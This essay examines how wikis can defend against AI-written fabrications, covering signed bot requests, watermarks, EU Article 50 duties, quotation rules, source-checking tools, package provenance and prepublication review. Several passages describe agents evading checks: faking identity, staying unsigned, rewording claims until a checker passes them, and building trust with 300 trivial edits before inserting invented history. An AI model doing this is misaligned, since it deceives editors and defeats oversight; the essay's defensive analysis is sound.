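Suppose a scrupulous company runs an agent that adds a sentence to a wiki saying the Harrow Lane footbridge opened in 1911. The company signs the edit, the account's page names the company and the model, and the text carries a watermark. The footnote cites page 203 of Whitcombe's article, which in this version is real and discusses the bridge but gives no opening date. The wiki publishes a signed copy of its database every month, and the copy includes the sentence.

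| Record | What a reader can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The company's agent made the edit | True |
| Build | The reader's copy of the database matches the one the wiki published | True |
| Source | Page 203 gives 1911 as the opening date | False |

The claim is unsupported even though nobody has lied about who wrote the sentence or tampered with the file. Only the source record helps establish whether the claim has support.

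Once somebody has found the mistake, editors can still use the authorship record to work out whom to ask and which other edits to check, but it can't replace reading page 203. Source records are limited too, because page 203 would support a false claim if Whitcombe had printed the wrong year or had copied it from Wikipedia.

### Disclosure and signed requests

The easiest authorship record to create is a statement by whoever makes the edit. English Wikipedia requires bots to declare themselves, and Korean Wikipedia's WikiVault tags its own translations. But an agent that discloses it is an AI may be blocked, as TomWikiAssist was.

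False declarations are also easy to make. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes crawlers that fake their identities, ignore sites' instructions for bots, and get around speed limits. "Anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'", they warn. Their evidence is about programs that copy pages, but an agent that edits pages could do the same.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing an identity that is harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works like this:

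1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret, and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. Each time the agent contacts a site, its software signs the request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The site fetches the published key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the request. As Meunier and Major make clear, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. It does give the site a name it can recognise, log, limit or block.

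Signed requests would have helped with DSEWiki, where outsiders had only indirect clues to who ran the agents. If OpenAI's software had signed every request and the wiki's software had recorded the signatures, the moderator could have known whom to contact on the first evening. The software around the model adds the signature, so unlike TomWikiAssist's statements, it doesn't depend on the model being honest about itself.

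The draft's basic signature doesn't cover the body of a request, which contains the text when an agent saves an edit to a wiki. The signature may cover only the name of the site, in which case anyone who obtains a copy of the request can attach the signature to different text and send it to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. An agent can prevent this reuse by also signing a digest, a short code calculated from the text, but the draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A wiki that wants proof of who sent a particular sentence would have to require the digest.

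An agent that doesn't want to be recognised can leave its requests unsigned. Most web requests have no signature, including those from ordinary people's browsers, so a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing one. A site may refuse unsigned requests or ask for a signature, but a wiki that did this for all edits would shut out its human editors. An operator whose address gets blocked can also publish new keys at another address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for "honest clients" that want sites to recognise them. HermeneuticMind, which hid behind home internet connections, would not have signed its requests.

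### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model writes. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and nudges the model towards one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of any text written without the key.

The count is convincing only in longer passages. By chance alone, at least 130 of 200 words would be favoured in about one text in 75,000. At least 13 of 20 words, the same share, would be favoured in 13% of texts. A watermark can therefore be clear in a whole article, but usually not in a single sentence added to an old one.

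Rewriting or translating a watermarked passage replaces many of the words the watermark favours and weakens its pattern. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can skip the watermarking step. Labels stored in a file's metadata are lost when someone copies the text into a wiki's edit box. Like AI-text detectors, watermarks can't show whether a claim is supported. Their advantage is that unmarked human text should very rarely trigger a false alarm if the threshold is strict.

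### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure and marking. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the dates and main exceptions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under their own name.

| Duty | Who must comply | In force from | Exceptions that matter here |
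|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Cases where it is obvious |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August | Source code, very short strings, help with standard editing |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Professional users | 2 August 2026 | Text that a person has properly reviewed and takes legal responsibility for |

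The marking duty now also covers older systems, whose grace period ended on 2 December. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to use several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. This requirement would clearly cover an agent that answers editors on a talk page. It is less clear whether it covers one that saves an edit and never replies to anyone, because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice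 can settle such questions.

Many people who put AI text into wikis have no duty to label it. The Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission gives students' homework as an example. A volunteer who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into Wikipedia seems to be exempt too, as do most of Wiki Education's students. OKA probably isn't, because it pays its translators. Wikipedia has no duty to label text that others post, because a site that only hosts such material doesn't count as a user of the AI system. The Commission encourages hosts to preserve any marks and labels.

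The rules could be more useful against the AI-written news sites that French Wikipedia cites. The operators of these sites count as professional users because they earn money from them. They must label articles on public affairs that they publish without human review, and correcting spelling or grammar doesn't count as review. A Wikipedia editor who saw the label would know not to cite the page. But operators who invent journalists to make their sites look real are unlikely to add a label voluntarily.

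The exception for research covers testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Posting on a stranger's live wiki, as OpenAI's agents did on DSEWiki, looks like real-world testing, although those posts came before the duties took effect.

Authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Such fines should matter to a large AI company, but they do little about an anonymous account on a small wiki, because an authority must first identify the agent's operator, who has withheld their identity.

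### Asking for the passage

A wiki could require everyone who adds a claim to quote the sentence in the source that supports it, or at least give the page number. Wikipedia's citation templates have fields for both, but editors can usually leave the quotation out.

For the Harrow Lane claim, the contributor would have to quote a sentence from page 203 that gives the date 1911, and no such sentence exists. A person who had relied on a chatbot would discover this on opening the article, and an agent would have to drop the claim or invent a quotation. If the article is online, ordinary software can search it for the quotation and flag a mismatch within seconds. If the contributor quotes a real but irrelevant sentence, any reader can see that it does not support the claim without consulting the article.

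This rule puts the work on the person who already has the source and needs only a minute to copy a sentence. It also applies equally to human and AI text, so nobody has to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a passage.

Requiring a supporting quotation for every citation would be a nuisance in some cases. An honest summary of a whole chapter may have no single supporting sentence, and a figure may come from a table. Software can't search a printed book that nobody has scanned, so a fabricated quotation from one could last as long as any other false footnote, though a page number would make it quicker to check by hand.

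Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes a new exercise that teaches a version of this check. Participants choose an article containing text that Pangram flagged, read the cited source and try to verify the claim. They will also check one another's claims against the sources in peer review. Even students who never use a chatbot will practise verifying claims against sources, a check that most of the flagged articles failed.

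### Tools that compare claims with sources

Software can also help judge whether a passage supports a claim. An early example was SIDE, which researchers described in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, SIDE's developers trained it on references from Wikipedia's featured articles, which editors consider the site's best. It flagged citations that seemed unlikely to support their claims and searched the web for better ones.

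Among the 10% of citations that SIDE rated most likely to fail, people preferred its suggested replacement 70% of the time. In a broader test with Wikipedia users, only 21% preferred SIDE's citation, while 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference, according to Scientific American. The computational scientist Aleksandra Urman took the 39% to mean that users liked neither citation. If she is right, an editor would still have to find a source in those cases.

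Both results measure preference. Neither gives the share of bad citations that SIDE missed or the share of good ones that it flagged.

Volunteers now use general language models to check whether sources support claims. A script by the Wikipedia editor Phlsph7 (*Source Verification AI Assistant*, 2023) looks for sentences in a source that support a claim and quotes them. A newer tool, described by Alaexis in *AI Source Verification* and updated in March 2026, lets an editor click on a footnote and get a verdict on whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A quotation is easier to trust than a verdict alone, because the editor can compare it with the source.

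A checker first has to work out which text a footnote is meant to support. A volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, describes two ways to do this. Either a language model decides, or a fixed rule selects all the text back to the previous footnote or the start of the paragraph. If the checker selects too much text, it may mark a good source as failing to support a claim that belongs to another footnote.

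The same volunteer finds that general models usually work well and that a simple open one, Apertus, is good enough. But there is little published evidence on how often these tools make mistakes. The volunteer could share records of about 100 checks. Even if people had checked every answer and found 90 correct, the tool's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

The effect of the errors would also depend on the kind of text. Suppose a checker gives the right verdict on 90% of good footnotes and 90% of bad ones, and an editor runs it on 1,000 footnotes from each kind of text below. The shares of bad footnotes are assumptions.

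| Text checked | Share of footnotes that are bad | "Not supported" verdicts that are right | "Supported" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful human writing | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Unreviewed AI drafts | 60% | 93% | 14% |

Half of the footnotes the tool flags in careful human writing are sound. In AI drafts, most of the flagged footnotes are bad, but so is one in seven of those that pass. An editor who reads only the sources for flagged footnotes would leave 60 of the original 600 bad footnotes in place.

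Agents can use the same tools before they post. This helps if an agent drops claims that fail. But if it keeps rewording a claim until the checker accepts it, the surviving errors will be the ones the checker is worst at spotting. A second model, or a person who reads a random sample, would guard against this better than running the same checker again. None of these tools can detect that a source is itself an AI-written news story.

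### Signed build records

npm has offered signed build records since 2023, and PyPI since 2024. Suppose a project keeps its code in a public GitHub repository and uses an automated service to build its packages. During the build, the service confirms which repository and which set of instructions it is running. A signing service called Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts only a few minutes. The build uses it to sign a statement that links the finished package to that repository, and a public log keeps a permanent copy.

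The statement identifies the package by its hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash, so anyone can check that they have the same package.

This protects well against stolen passwords. A thief who has a developer's password may be able to upload a malicious package, but can't produce a record showing that it came from the project's own build. The record doesn't help if the thief gets malicious code into the repository itself, because the build will then sign the malicious version.

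A provenance record also doesn't make an invented package trustworthy. A stranger who registered a name such as react-codeshift could create a repository with the same name, build the package there and get a valid record that correctly names that repository. The record helps only a programmer who already knows which repository to expect, and a chatbot that invents a package can invent a repository address too.

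A build record can show whether a package came unaltered from the repository, but not whether the package's description is true. Many legitimate packages have no build record because creating one is optional.

An agent's operator could still use these records by keeping a list of trusted repositories and having the agent refuse any package without a valid record from one of them. This would stop most invented packages, but it would also block useful new ones until a person added their repositories to the list.

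### Holding edits until someone reviews them

Some Wikipedia editions hold edits from new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime. The software, FlaggedRevs, publishes trusted users' edits at once.

In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 Wikipedia editions, including the German, Russian, Arabic and Turkish ones, in the 12 months before and after they switched on prepublication moderation. They counted an edit as bad if another editor later reverted it. The table gives the immediate changes, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much a wiki's monthly totals normally vary.

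| Editors | Bad edits that readers could see | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| Registered, making their first edit | −1.76 | 0.00 |
| Registered, returning | −0.35 (not significant) | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 (not significant) |

Readers saw far fewer bad edits, partly because an edit that a reviewer rejects never reaches the public version. The system could still have failed if reviewers had approved nearly everything, but they evidently didn't.

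Holding edits for review seems to have affected when volunteers removed bad edits more than how many bad edits people submitted. The share of edits that volunteers reverted didn't change significantly in any group. The study can't show whether reviewers caught fabrications they would otherwise have missed, because it counts a sentence with a false footnote as a good edit if nobody reverted it. Reviewers who look mainly for vandalism would probably approve the Harrow Lane sentence.

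Holding an edit still helps when a reviewer does recognise a fabrication, because chatbots can pick up a published claim before anyone reverts it.

The effect on participation was smaller than critics had feared. Edits from people without accounts fell, but first edits from newly registered users didn't. Tran and colleagues treated the drop as failing their stricter significance test, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below that test's threshold of 0.00625, so the drop is probably real.

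Newcomers were slightly less likely to come back. Among registered newcomers whose first edit never went live, the model predicted that 67% would return for another session and that the system lowered this by about 2%. The study counted people as returning if they came back even once within 60 days, so it can't rule out that more people left later. It would also often have missed changes smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

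How well the review system works depends on how many reviewers a wiki has. German Wikipedia had 19,994, and they took a median of two hours to review an edit from someone without an account. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median was more than 13 days. The queue that holds back vandalism could also delay a correction to a living person's biography.

These costs have limited the spread of FlaggedRevs. The Wikimedia Foundation paused new installations in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time they required. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale. FlaggedRevs also doesn't tell contributors whether a reviewer has accepted or rejected their edit, so newcomers lose a chance to learn from the decision.

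A patient agent could get past the review queue by making harmless edits first. German Wikipedia automatically trusts registered editors after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments, so an agent could make 300 spelling corrections and then start adding invented history. The hoaxer Zhemao would also have qualified easily. Wikis could instead hold edits for review based on what they contain, such as a new footnote without a quotation, however long the editor has been active.

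### What the defences cost

The main burden of checking is the time it takes reviewers. If 1,000 new footnotes arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to check, volunteers need 167 hours a day. If a quotation cuts each check to two minutes, they need 33 hours, which is still a heavy load. But a wiki could check a random fifth of the footnotes in under seven hours a day and look more closely at contributors whose footnotes fail. Wiki Education's month-long cleanup shows how much time it can take to check later instead.

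A quotation rule might drive newcomers away more than FlaggedRevs did, because they would have to do extra work, not just wait. Nobody seems to have measured this. The rule would probably discourage careful contributors who find the form confusing, as well as those who never read the source.

False accusations of AI use are hardest on people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. Someone who wrote every word can't easily prove it, and a detector's score gives them nothing specific to answer. But someone accused of citing a source that doesn't support a claim can point to the page that does, which settles the matter in minutes if the editor was wrong. This is a good reason to base warnings on citations that fail verification, as Wikipedia's rule for OKA's translators does, and to treat suspected AI use only as a reason to check the citations.

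### A ban, or help that people verify

Supporters of English Wikipedia's ban on AI-written article text argue that volunteers couldn't keep up with checking it otherwise. A rule that allowed AI text if its contributor had checked it would not save volunteers much time, because the only way to confirm that the contributor checked it properly is to check it again.

Amy Bruckman, who has written a book on whether to believe Wikipedia, accepts AI-written first drafts if humans edit the text and check its sources, according to the University of Edinburgh. She also calls unreviewed AI content "a form of vandalism", so she and the ban's supporters disagree mainly about drafts that people have reviewed.

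Automation also has a long history on Wikipedia. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that the site's first bot wrote articles from US census results and that bots generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. It also cites interviews in which editors accepted machine learning tools but wanted people to keep overall control. An editor can check thousands of a census bot's articles against the source table because the bot copies each number from a known row, but a language model's paragraph has no such link to its sources unless somebody adds one.

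For English Wikipedia, the ban is a reasonable stopgap. It deters people who follow rules and saves time when AI text is easy to recognise. But it also forbids some accurate, well-checked writing, and it becomes less effective as AI text gets harder to detect. A rule requiring a supporting passage for every new claim would still work then, and would also catch human hoaxers and careless writers. Volunteers would need better software and more reviewers before they could enforce it across seven million articles.

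Neither rule would have saved DSEWiki, where one volunteer had to do all the enforcement. Holding every edit from an unknown account for review would have helped more. The agents could still have filled the queue, but the moderator could have left their pages there unread.
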